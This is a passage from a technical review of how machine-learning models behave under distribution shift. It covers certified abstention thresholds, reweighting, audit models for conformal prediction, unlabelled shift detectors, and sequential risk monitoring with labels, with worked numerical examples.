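| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

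With 179 cases, a model passes the test if it makes at most 11 errors. A model with a true error rate of 10% passes about 4.9% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 5% passes about 81% of the time.

The sample size needed per group rises slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, although the total rises much faster. A narrow margin requires a far larger sample. The gap between 9% and 10% is one-fifth as wide as the gap between 5% and 10%, and sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The narrower gap alone therefore multiplies the required sample size by 25, and the actual factor is about 30.

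These figures understate the number of labels needed to certify every group. Only answered cases count, so a model that answers half its cases needs twice as many labels. The 80% chance of passing applies to each group separately, so on average 40 of 50 groups would pass. If the results are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is about one in 70,000.

Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed. With the true error rates known, the best merging that Priye and colleagues' software could find raised average coverage by 15.7 percentage points over making the groups similar in size. When the software used estimated rates directly, the gain was only 0.5 points, because it favoured groupings that looked good by chance. In another set of simulations, using separate labels to choose among candidate groupings gained 6.0 points.

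But merging groups on statistical grounds can combine groups that somebody needs to keep apart. In a test on a collection of requests to a digital assistant, sorted into 18 scenarios, forbidding merges across scenarios reduced coverage by 17 to 25 points. On average, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios then contained any certified group.

### More requests that the model cannot handle

For the shift experiments, Priye and colleagues used CLINC, a dataset of requests that a model must sort by what the user wants. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the supported purposes, make up 6.25% of the pool used for evaluation but 18.18% of the official test set, so the official test set is itself shifted relative to the pool.

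The team ran 30 repetitions with each of five trained models, keeping the calibration and deployment requests separate. They chose eleven scenarios in advance. Some changed only the share of out-of-scope requests (label shift), and others changed whether the model's answers were right.

When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, precision at the old thresholds was 75.3%, below the certified target of 90%.

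The first repair, exact reweighting, used the true old and new proportions of out-of-scope requests. It discarded calibration requests at random until the mix matched deployment. If 6.25% of the calibration requests are out of scope at the start, this keeps all of those and about one in six of the others, so 1,000 labelled requests shrink to about 208. Precision recovered to 93.5%, and the model answered 45.5% of requests.

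Part of the lost coverage is unavoidable. With 30% of requests out of scope, a model that answered every supported request and nothing else would have 70% coverage. The rest is probably lost because the test has fewer cases and because a stricter threshold also rejects supported requests on which the model is unsure.

In practice developers have to estimate the weights, and the second repair did so with a classifier. Coverage was higher, at 68.7%, but precision was only 86.7%, so the repaired policy still missed its target. Per 1,000 requests, it answered roughly 230 more than exact reweighting did and got about 60 of those wrong. (This is approximate, because the precision figures leave out repetitions in which the model answered nothing.)

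Label shift could be repaired because the calibration data already contained both kinds of request, with correct records of how the model did on each, and only the proportions were wrong. The results with estimated weights show how much the repair depends on getting those proportions right. Detecting that the proportions have changed may be easier than estimating them. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports that a simple test on the counts of predicted labels caught most shifts in class proportions.

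### When correct answers become errors

In the other scenarios, Priye and colleagues kept the requests the same and turned a fraction of the model's confident, correct answers into errors. This is concept shift, so every weight is 1, as in the flipped world, and reweighting leaves the certificate unchanged. The certificate is then wrong because the calibration data still count the model as correct on requests where it now fails.

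The remedy that worked was recalibrating on labels from deployment. With 5% of the confident correct answers changed, recalibration brought precision to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. With 10% changed, none of the repeated runs produced a certificate, so the model answered no requests.

That total refusal is correct. If one in ten confident correct answers has become an error, and the score does not distinguish those answers from the rest, then even a model that used to be perfect is wrong 10% of the time at any strict threshold. That error rate is at the limit, and more labels would only confirm it. At 5%, some margin remains, but it is narrower than before, so certification takes more labels for the same reason it did with 9% errors in the table.

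The team also tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals 40 times, with a correction for the number of checks. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers had changed, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs. Priye and colleagues conclude that monitoring reacts too slowly to protect the requests a model has already answered.

The detection rate depends heavily on what the alarm is for, as well as on how many labels it gets, so this result is not a general limit on monitoring with labels. Suppose the error rate among answered requests rises from a known 5% to 7.5%. In 2,000 labelled answers, that rise is about five standard errors, and a test for any increase would usually catch it even after a correction for 80 checks. A monitor that looks for an error rate above the certified 10% would correctly raise no alarm. The point about answers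 already given holds for any monitor of this kind, since errors must happen before it can count them.

### A second model to predict the first one's errors

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses new labels to learn where an old model now fails, rather than only to reset a threshold. It starts from conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible labels for each case. Calibrating it on target data brings the correct label back into 90% of these lists, but only on average, so the lists can still miss it far more often on unfamiliar cases.

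The method splits the labelled target cases in half. On the first half, it records whether the old model was right about each case and trains an audit model to predict this. The audit model can use the input, the old model's confidence, and how far the case lies from the old training data. The method saves the second half for calibration.

One version of the method corrects the old model's probabilities. Suppose the old model gives a 99% probability of a tumour, but the audit model estimates that this answer has only a 60% chance of being right. The corrected probabilities are 60% for a tumour and 40% for no tumour, so a list that aims for 90% will often include both. With more than two classes, the method must also estimate how to divide the remaining probability among the other labels. Ordinary conformal calibration on the second half then guarantees the 90% average, however bad the audit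 model is.

A second version keeps the old model's scores but calibrates for groups defined by the audit model's output, such as all cases with an estimated reliability below 70%. It guarantees 90% in each of these groups. They may differ from the groups one would get from the true reliabilities, and for those the guarantee is weaker:

hit rate in a true group ≥ 90% − 1.1 × (share of all cases placed in the wrong group) / (true group's share of all cases)

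A small auditing error greatly lowers the guaranteed hit rate for a small group. If 10% of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the guaranteed hit rate for the unreliable ones is 68%.

Zhou and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary conformal prediction and with a new model trained on half of the target labels. Each entry below gives the hit rate on the cases where the old model was least reliable, followed by the average length of all lists. All overall hit rates were close to 90%.

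| Shift and number of target labels | Ordinary | New model | Audit, corrected probabilities | Audit, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on 10% of inputs (1,000) | 44.8%, 1.2 | 67.6%, 2.4 | 84.0%, 1.8 | 90.2%, 1.9 |
| Ambiguous inputs twice as common (5,000) | 74.4%, 1.9 | 82.1%, 2.1 | 84.9%, 2.1 | 81.7%, 2.0 |
| Images from a second hospital (2,000) | 24.1%, 1.04 | 91.1%, 1.13 | 89.7%, 1.03 | 87.9%, 1.06 |
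| Low-contrast photographs (2,000) | 45.8%, 1.9 | 81.0%, 5.6 | 88.8%, 3.5 | 80.3%, 2.7 |

The first row is a synthetic concept shift with five classes. The inputs keep their distribution, but a tenth of them now get random labels, and a single feature determines which inputs are affected. The audit has a clear advantage because learning that one boundary is much easier than relearning the whole task. Its lists for the affected inputs contained about four of the five labels on average. Lists that long are nearly useless to a user, but no method can do much better when the labels are random.

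In the second row, which covers a synthetic covariate shift, neither version reached 90% on the hard inputs, even with 5,000 labels. The version with corrected probabilities did reach 90% when the researchers supplied the true reliabilities, so the weak point was the audit model's estimates.

The hospital test used tissue images from the *WILDS* collection, with 90% of target images from the old hospital and 10% from another. The new model did slightly better than the audits on the least reliable images, although its lists were longer. It had trained from scratch on only 1,000 images, and continuing to train the old model on them might have given a stronger baseline.

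The audit is much less effective with few labels. In the first test, with 200 labels, the hit rates on the affected inputs were 66.8% and 74.1%. The new model reached 81.1%, but only by listing almost four of the five labels for every input. Zhou and colleagues name the quality of the audit model as the main limitation, and splitting scarce labels lowers that quality further. They also describe a way to use the data to choose between auditing and retraining, but it requires setting aside more of the labels.

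### How natural shifts differ from artificial ones

The artificial shifts are very useful because everybody knows what changed. But the experimenters chose the size of each shift, so the results don't measure how often a 30% share of out-of-scope requests or a 5% change in outcomes occurs in deployment.

They also chose shifts of a single type. Exact reweighting worked on CLINC because the added out-of-scope requests were like the old ones. In a real service, a sudden rise in such requests probably has a cause, such as a new product that customers ask about. Those requests would differ from the ones in the calibration data, so knowing their exact share would not be enough to restore the certificate.

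Perhaps the most important choice in designing these experiments is whether the new errors are predictable. In the first audit test, one feature identifies them completely, while the total refusal on CLINC makes sense if the score is unrelated to them. Natural concept shifts can resemble either case. If a mail provider decides that newsletters are spam, the errors fall on newsletters, and an audit model could learn this from a modest number of labels. An audit model has little to learn from when the change depends on something missing from the data, such as English skills in the Puerto Rico example.

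In these experiments, the fresh labels also came from the same distribution as the final test cases. That would no longer hold if a fraudster changed tactics again after the recalibration, and Zhou and colleagues leave continuing shifts to future work. Sometimes the system itself changes the distribution. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies software that decides which possible failures in a power grid need a detailed check. The controller's actions alter the state of the grid, so historical data generally don't match deployment data, and the correct weights are unknown. The method is instead calibrated on a fresh sample from deployment.

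Certificates have been tested on natural shifts, but the evidence so far is limited. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested a selective certificate on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set. The certificate allowed an error rate of up to 5% among answered images, and none of ten runs exceeded that limit. This is encouraging, given that ordinary accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the same set. But the certificate required the model to answer only 1% of images, and a model that answers only when it is very confident may avoid most of the harder ones. Even if the runs were independent, ten without a violation would also be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Yu and Liu call the result descriptive and do not claim that their guarantee holds under a shift.

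## Trials of detectors that need no labels

While developers wait for new labels, they can check whether the incoming data still look like the test data. A shift detector automates this by comparing recent inputs, or the model's outputs on them, with a reference sample from the source. It raises an alarm if chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test takes as its null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. It computes a test statistic, a number that tends to grow as the samples become less alike. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Most detectors raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%, so when nothing has changed, about one check in 20 gives a false alarm.

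In the running example, take a reference sample of 900 type A cases and 100 of type B, and a recent sample with 500 of each. The chi-squared test works on counts like these:

1. Pool the samples. Together they contain 1,400 A cases and 600 B cases.
2. Work out the expected counts. Under the null hypothesis, each sample should have about 700 A and 300 B.
3. Add up (observed − expected)²/expected over the four counts. Each count is off by 200, so the sum is 2 × 200²/700 + 2 × 200²/300 = 381.
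4. Compare the sum with the limit. With two types, chance pushes it above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The test therefore raises an alarm. Even a recent sample of just 25 A and 25 B would be enough, giving a statistic of about 73.

In the flipped world, the recent sample again has about 900 A cases and 100 B cases, so the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, however large the samples are.

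Real inputs rarely fall into two types, so other tests compare them more generally. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity score for each pair of cases, often exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. Its squared value is

MMD² = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new cases)

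If two cases have similarity 1 when they are of the same type and 0 otherwise, the change from 90/10 to 50/50 gives 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. The flipped labels give 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.82 = 0. To get a p-value, the detector repeatedly shuffles all the cases into two random groups and counts how often the resulting value is at least as large as the real one.

A domain classifier, which supplies importance weights by telling old cases from new ones, can also detect shift. If the distributions are the same, it can do no better than chance on cases held back from its training. In the running example, the best rule is to call every A case old and every B case new, which is right for 90% of old cases and 50% of new ones. On 500 old and 500 new held-back cases, this rule would be right about 700 times, compared with 500 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16.

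A detector can also count the deployed model's own predicted labels. Lipton and colleagues proposed this as a test for label shift, alongside their method for estimating the new class proportions. If the confusion matrix can be inverted, any change in the class proportions changes the proportions of the predictions. For the diagnostic test, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% cuts the alarm rate from 13.5% to 5.85%, and about 230 people in each sample are enough for an 80% chance of detecting this. The weak test from the earlier example raises an alarm for 55% of ill people and 50% of well ones. Its alarm rate would fall only from 50.5% to 50.05%, and the same chance of detection would take more than 190,000 people in each sample.

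### The founding comparison

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise to images; rotated, moved and enlarged them; made small changes designed to fool the model; removed some or all examples of one class; and combined some of these shifts. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and the detectors received between 10 and 10,000 new images.

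Several of the detectors run a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number that describes an image. This test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that number in the two samples. Running K tests gives K chances of a false alarm, so the team used the Bonferroni correction and reported a shift only if at least one p-value was below 5%/K. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that some of the detectors caught.

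| What the detector compares | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's class probabilities | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by an untrained network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| The model's predicted labels | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old or new, by domain classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

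The detector based on the model's class probabilities did best overall, although the theory behind it covers only label shift. It is also convenient, because a deployed classifier usually computes these probabilities anyway. It still missed many of the smaller shifts. With 1,000 images, it detected 54% of the shifts that affected only 10% of the images. It detected the removal of examples from one class only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Some of those removals were tiny, since removing a tenth of one of ten classes changes about 1% of the data.

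The ranking also depends on the data and on which shifts the researchers simulate. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt ran a similar comparison on 21 tabular datasets with ten types of shift. With 1,000 cases, tests on the individual input columns were correct 69% of the time, against 54% for tests on class probabilities. When the researchers removed part of the largest class, the tests on class probabilities did better but detected only 23% of the shifts, compared with 11% for the tests on input columns and none for a domain classifier. When the researchers instead kept mainly the majority cases closest to the minority class, the tests on input columns detected every shift, and those on class probabilities detected 44%.

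Using both kinds of test raised overall accuracy to 75%. Part of that gain came from replacing the Bonferroni limit, which is too strict when the tests overlap. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt instead compared random splits of the source data 100 times and set the limit so that 5% of these comparisons raised an alarm.

Outputs can also stay the same when inputs change in ways that don't matter for the label. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, trained a network to name simple drawn shapes and then changed the shapes' size or position. Tests on the predicted labels never detected these changes, however many images were used, and tests on the class probabilities detected them only in some cases with large samples. This is probably because the network keeps little information beyond what it needs to name the shape. The paper calls these changes "concept shift", but there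 the term refers to a change in a visible property, and the correct labels stay the same. Missing such changes is a failure if the goal is to detect any change in the data, but it may be an advantage if the goal is to check whether the model still works.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested detectors on a large natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that detects 14 findings such as pneumonia. During the shift, a previously uncommon pattern of lung changes spread quickly, while fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

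The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, barely changed. But an MMD test on compressed images combined with model outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are a poor indicator of data drift.

This doesn't show whether the drift was harmful. The model may have continued to recognise the 14 findings as well as before. But AUROC compares positives with negatives, so it stays the same when only their proportions change, even if far more of the alarms become false. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the score didn't measure whether the model recognised the new disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such labels less accurate too.

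They also give a good reason to watch the inputs even when some labels are available. Suppose the developers in the running example label 90 type A cases and 10 type B cases every month to match the original mix. After type B has grown to half of all cases, they would still estimate accuracy at about 95%, when it is 84%. An alarm from a detector would prompt them to change the sample.

The detectors needed many images to detect subtler changes. Kore and colleagues took samples of 4,000 images and replaced part of the newer sample with images of patients from a single group. Replacing 5% with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined detector, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. For male patients it took 40%, and with samples of 500 images the detector never reached significance. A clinic that takes 50 X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

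### Watching a language model's decisions

One might expect a model to be less sure of unfamiliar cases, so its confidence is a natural thing to monitor. *SHIFT-JEV*, a study from October 2026, tested several confidence signals on small language models that choose from a list of options, such as which team should receive a support ticket. The software numbers the options and reads the probability that the model assigns to each number as its answer. The main tests used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

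The researchers calibrated the system mainly on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and school science questions. They then changed the subject, the class proportions or the list of options, or added requests that fitted none of the specific options. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 73% on the familiar tasks to 18% on sorting bank customers' requests into 77 types, and the larger model's fell from 91% to 55%, while both remained far too confident.

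The system can abstain when its estimated risk of error is too high. The researchers set the threshold for abstaining much as Priye and colleagues did. They certified, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of answers would be wrong on data like the calibration data. On nine shifted datasets with three training runs each, the error rate exceeded 10% in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger one. The models answered 33% and 60% of the shifted requests. When the researchers removed the correct option, so that every possible answer was wrong, both models still answered about 60% of the time.

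Most runs produced no certificate when the error rate had to be at most 5%. In five of six runs, the system refused even the familiar requests, largely because 400 cases were too few to certify such a low rate.

The researchers built streams of 200 familiar requests followed by 200 more, some or all of which came from a shifted dataset. Two of the detectors in the table add up a signal's deviations from its normal level until the total passes a limit. One tracks the model's highest option probability, and the other tracks the distance from each input's embedding (the model's internal representation of the text) to its nearest neighbours in the reference data. The third detector runs a chi-squared test on the last 50 predicted labels. The figures are detection rates for the smaller and then the larger model when all of the later requests were shifted.

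| What the detector monitors | New subject | Requests outside the list | New class proportions | Altered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% |
| Embedding distance | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% |
| Predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% |

If most of the news suddenly concerns sport, each story still looks familiar and the model's confidence in its predictions stays about the same. But the mix of predicted topics changes, and the chi-squared test detected this after about 36 requests on average. When only half of the later requests were shifted, it detected the change in 80% and 86% of the streams.

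The detector in the table measures how unusual each input is on its own, so this result should not count against embeddings in general. In the running example, every type B case has close neighbours in the reference data, so its distance stays small however common type B becomes. MMD compares the whole mix of inputs and would detect the change.

The class proportions in these tests were also extreme, with the most common topic 10 or 100 times as common as the rarest. A milder change would take longer to detect. With no shift, the chi-squared test raised false alarms in 6% of streams for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one. The researchers had set its threshold to keep false alarms to 5%, and they conclude this calibration was somewhat optimistic.

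After an alarm, the system switches to a stricter threshold for answering. With the larger model and the most extreme class proportions, this cut the share of streams with more than 10% wrong answers from 20% to zero. On general-knowledge questions, where the model was often confidently wrong, the share fell only from 100% to 84%. For the smaller model on requests outside the list, the share rose from 20% to 38%, because the stricter threshold removed answers without making the remaining ones more likely to be correct.

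### Harmless and harmful changes

The strength of an alarm is a poor guide to how much a shift harms accuracy. If type B grows from 10% to 11% of cases in the running example, accuracy falls by only 0.28 points. The chi-squared test would usually miss this change with 1,000 cases in each sample. With 100,000 in each, the statistic would be about 53, far above the limit of 3.84, although the drop in accuracy would be the same. If type B disappeared, 1,000 cases in each sample would give a statistic of about 105, even though accuracy would rise to 98%.

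Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts in real data. Their detectors flagged the standard division of MNIST into training and test digits, which is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the difference had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it did not harm the classifier. In another test, the old data showed objects photographed from one side and the new data from the other. The detectors flagged the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

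They suggest collecting true labels for the cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the cases in the sample. This is a sensible way to follow up an alarm, although the model may do worse on the most unusual cases than on the rest. The check would miss the flipped labels, because no alarm would prompt anybody to collect true labels.

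Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that could not affect a model's answers. They used two chest X-ray networks whose last layer computes 18 outputs from 1,024 internal numbers. The layer uses only certain combinations of those numbers, so they can change in many ways without affecting any output. An MMD test on a summary of the internal numbers flagged all six such changes, while the same test on the outputs flagged none. On 30 ordinary image changes, such as blur and lower contrast, the internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

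They then tested which signals could predict the harm from a kind of image change the predictor had not seen. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The average movement of the predicted probabilities worked best, with less than half the error of a baseline that always predicted the average harm. The internal signals did no better than the baseline. But when they measured harm as a loss of AUROC, an internal signal predicted it best, and the movement of the probabilities did worse than the baseline.

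A team has to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses a detector. The two networks had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on the full test set, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75. Two better networks gave the same result in the test with unchanged outputs, so the poor quality of the original ones is unlikely to have been the cause.

### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

After a detector signals a shift, a team still needs to know how the shift affects the model. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose recreating the shift on old data with known labels and measuring its effect on the model.

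The main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will not renew. A drop in recorded listening may mean that people are listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. But the recorded inputs can look the same if the software failed to match users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case users are no more likely to leave than before.

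Importance weighting treats the fall as a real change in the users. In a demonstration, its estimate of the model's F1 score was off by only 0.01 when listening had really fallen. When the matching had failed, it was off by 0.16, while simply assuming no change would have been off by 0.09. Leest and colleagues therefore treat changes in the users and faults in the data separately:

1. Find out from the software's own records what went wrong and how often, for example that age is missing for 60% of users.
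2. Delete age from a random 60% of the old, labelled records, and fill the gaps in the same way as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old records so that the fields the fault did not touch, such as country, match their current distribution.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

Repeating the test with one fault repaired estimates how much that repair would help. In week 6 of a simulated 12-week case, the software failed to match many users with their profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting the payment categories would have helped most, even though another fault affected more records.

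Leest and colleagues introduced faults into real datasets and tested the method on them. For missing data in the subscription example, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. Across twelve other datasets, the errors were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points respectively. These tests mostly assumed that somebody had already identified every fault correctly, and the estimates got worse when some faults went unnoticed.

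The method also assumes that the old data cover the current kinds of user, and that users with the same values in the untouched fields still have the same mix of other characteristics and outcomes. In the flipped world there is no fault to reproduce and nothing to reweight, so the method would miss the whole loss of accuracy. In week 8 of the subscription case, it missed a sharp drop in performance as the share of users who left nearly doubled within a week. The labels for that week arrived only 37 days later.

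## Monitoring the error rate with labels from deployment

Detectors that use no labels miss concept shift, but developers can detect any shift that raises the error rate by counting the model's mistakes on labelled deployment cases. If they label a random sample of incoming cases, the probability that the model errs on each one equals the target risk. In the running example, the model would make about 5 errors on 100 labelled cases in the stable world and about 22 in the flipped world. A harmless shift would not raise the expected number of errors.

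Monitoring detects deterioration only in the quantity it tracks. For example, the diagnostic test's error rate hardly changes when falling prevalence makes most of its alarms false, so a team that cares about false alarms has to count them separately.

### Repeated checks and the early drift detectors

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm at a single check, with a sample size fixed in advance. A monitoring team checks every day or after every label, and each check can produce a false alarm. With a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, five evenly spaced checks of a growing sample raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain eventually.

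In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated repeated checking with draws whose true average was 0.6. The usual lower confidence limit should exceed the true average 10% of the time, and it did when they checked each sample once. When they kept checking as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of runs in which the limit exceeded the true average at least once, giving a false alarm, soon passed 10%. A Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee but is more cautious than necessary here, because successive checks share most of their data.

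Early drift detectors dealt with this only partly. DDM, which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate p over the n labelled cases so far and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard deviations, and declares drift at three. No theorem limits how often it declares drift by chance over a long run.

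DDM also takes longer to detect drift after a long stable period. Suppose the flip in the running example comes after 1,000 labelled cases with an error rate of 4.8%, and p + s is at its lowest at that point. DDM would declare drift after about 80 more labels. After 10,000 stable cases it would need about 250, because the earlier correct predictions dilute the new errors.

ADWIN, by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà (2007), avoids the dilution. It keeps a window of recent results, splits it at many different points, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If the two averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part. Bifet and Gavaldà proved a bound on the probability of a false alarm at each step, but not over the whole time the monitor runs.

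### An alarm rule that stays valid at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas limit the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however often anyone looks at it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerated increase in risk, ε_tol, such as 5 percentage points.
2. From the labelled test set, compute an upper limit U on the source risk that is too low with probability at most δ_S.
3. After each deployment label, compute a lower limit L_t on the target risk. The probability that L_t is ever too high, at any time t, must be at most δ_T.
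4. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε_tol.

If the target risk has not risen by more than ε_tol, an alarm can occur only if U was too low or L_t was too high at some point. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, provided the loss is bounded and the cases are independent.

The limits in step 3 form a confidence sequence, a series of confidence limits that all hold at once with a stated probability. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the risk is higher than some value m. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After t cases it is

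K_t(m) = (1 + λ₁(Z₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(Z_t − m))

Here Z is 1 if the model erred on a case and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before the case's label arrives. If the true risk is m, each factor averages 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, a gambler in a fair game has a probability of at most δ of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 1/δ. Reaching that wealth is therefore strong evidence that the risk exceeds m. The lower limit L_t is the smallest m for which the gambler has not reached that wealth.

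With δ_S = δ_T = 2.5% in the running example, the test set's 48 errors in 1,000 cases give U = 6.3%. A tolerated increase of 4 percentage points puts the alarm level at 10.3%, and the gambler needs a wealth of 40. With λ = 1, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.897 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.897. The wealth reaches 40 after about 70 labels on average in the flipped world and tends to shrink in the stable world.

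Smaller increases take far longer to detect. If the risk rose to only 12%, even a gambler who knew the best bet size would need about 2,500 labels. A target risk between 8.8% and 10.3% is more than 4 points above the true source risk, yet it will probably never raise an alarm. A larger test set would lower U and narrow this range.

The betting version assumes that the risk stays the same throughout deployment. For gradual drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another confidence sequence, which bounds the running risk. This is the average risk over all deployment cases so far, so it changes slowly when a shift comes late. If the shift to the flipped world came after 10,000 stable cases, the running risk would take about 4,700 more cases to pass 10.3%.

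The remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them does. With endless restarts, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee now covers the average wait for one. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, that wait is at least 1/δ cases. To guarantee an average wait of 20,000 cases, the gambler's wealth must reach 20,000 instead of 40, which takes roughly 180 labels in the flipped world instead of 70. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the risk increases more.

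### Tests on corrupted images

Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in experiments why a monitor should measure increases in a model's error rate instead of visible changes in its inputs. They trained a small network on the MNIST digits, then gave it blurred digits, digits with a zigzag drawn across them, and digits that had been shifted and distorted slightly. The monitor was set to allow a 10-point increase in the error rate. Across 50 runs with each kind of change, only the shifted digits consistently raised an alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person.

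A second test used prediction sets for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The sets were meant to miss the right label at most 10% of the time, and the monitor allowed 5 percentage points more. The test applied three levels of artificial fog, and only the thickest consistently raised an alarm. Both tests used artificial damage and supplied every label, so they are evidence that the method works as designed but don't show that labels will be available in practice.

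### How many labels monitoring takes

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper limit on the number of labels needed for a single planned estimate. For a loss between 0 and 1, a one-sided limit with error probability δ lies within ε of the observed average if

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and a margin of 2.5 points, n is ln 20 / (2 × 0.025²), or about 2,400 labels. Continuous monitoring needs more labels. With the continuous version of Hoeffding's limit that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, the margin is still about 4 points after 2,400 labels and reaches 2.5 points after about 8,000.

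These numbers are higher than a good model needs, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable loss possible. When the true error rate is 5%, the usual normal approximation requires only about 210 labels for a single look. Confidence sequences that adapt to the observed variance, such as the betting version, achieve part of this reduction, and in the simulations they detected harmful shifts with fewer labels. But small increases still take many labels to detect. In the experiment by Priye and colleagues, 2,000 labelled probes detected a small change in only 11.3% of runs.

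### Adding labels from a second model

If true labels are scarce, a second model can label the rest of the traffic. Its labels will contain mistakes, which would bias a simple error count. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to remove that bias. With full reliance on the second model, the estimate is

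(error rate on unlabelled cases, by model-made labels) + (error rate on labelled cases, by true labels) − (error rate on labelled cases, by model-made labels)

Suppose the error rate measured with the second model's labels is 16% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On another 100 cases that have true labels, the error rate is 15% with the second model's labels and 22% with the true ones. The second model's labels underestimate the error rate on those 100 cases by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 16 + (22 − 15) = 23%.

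The two terms that use model-made labels cancel on average, however bad the second model is. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas and prove the same limit on false alarms, with no assumption about the second model. A number η multiplies the two terms and sets how heavily the estimate relies on them. The monitor can adjust η over time, as long as each adjustment uses only past data.

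In their tests, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, and the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm was a lenient 25%. As noise in the images gradually increased, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm in the period tested. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

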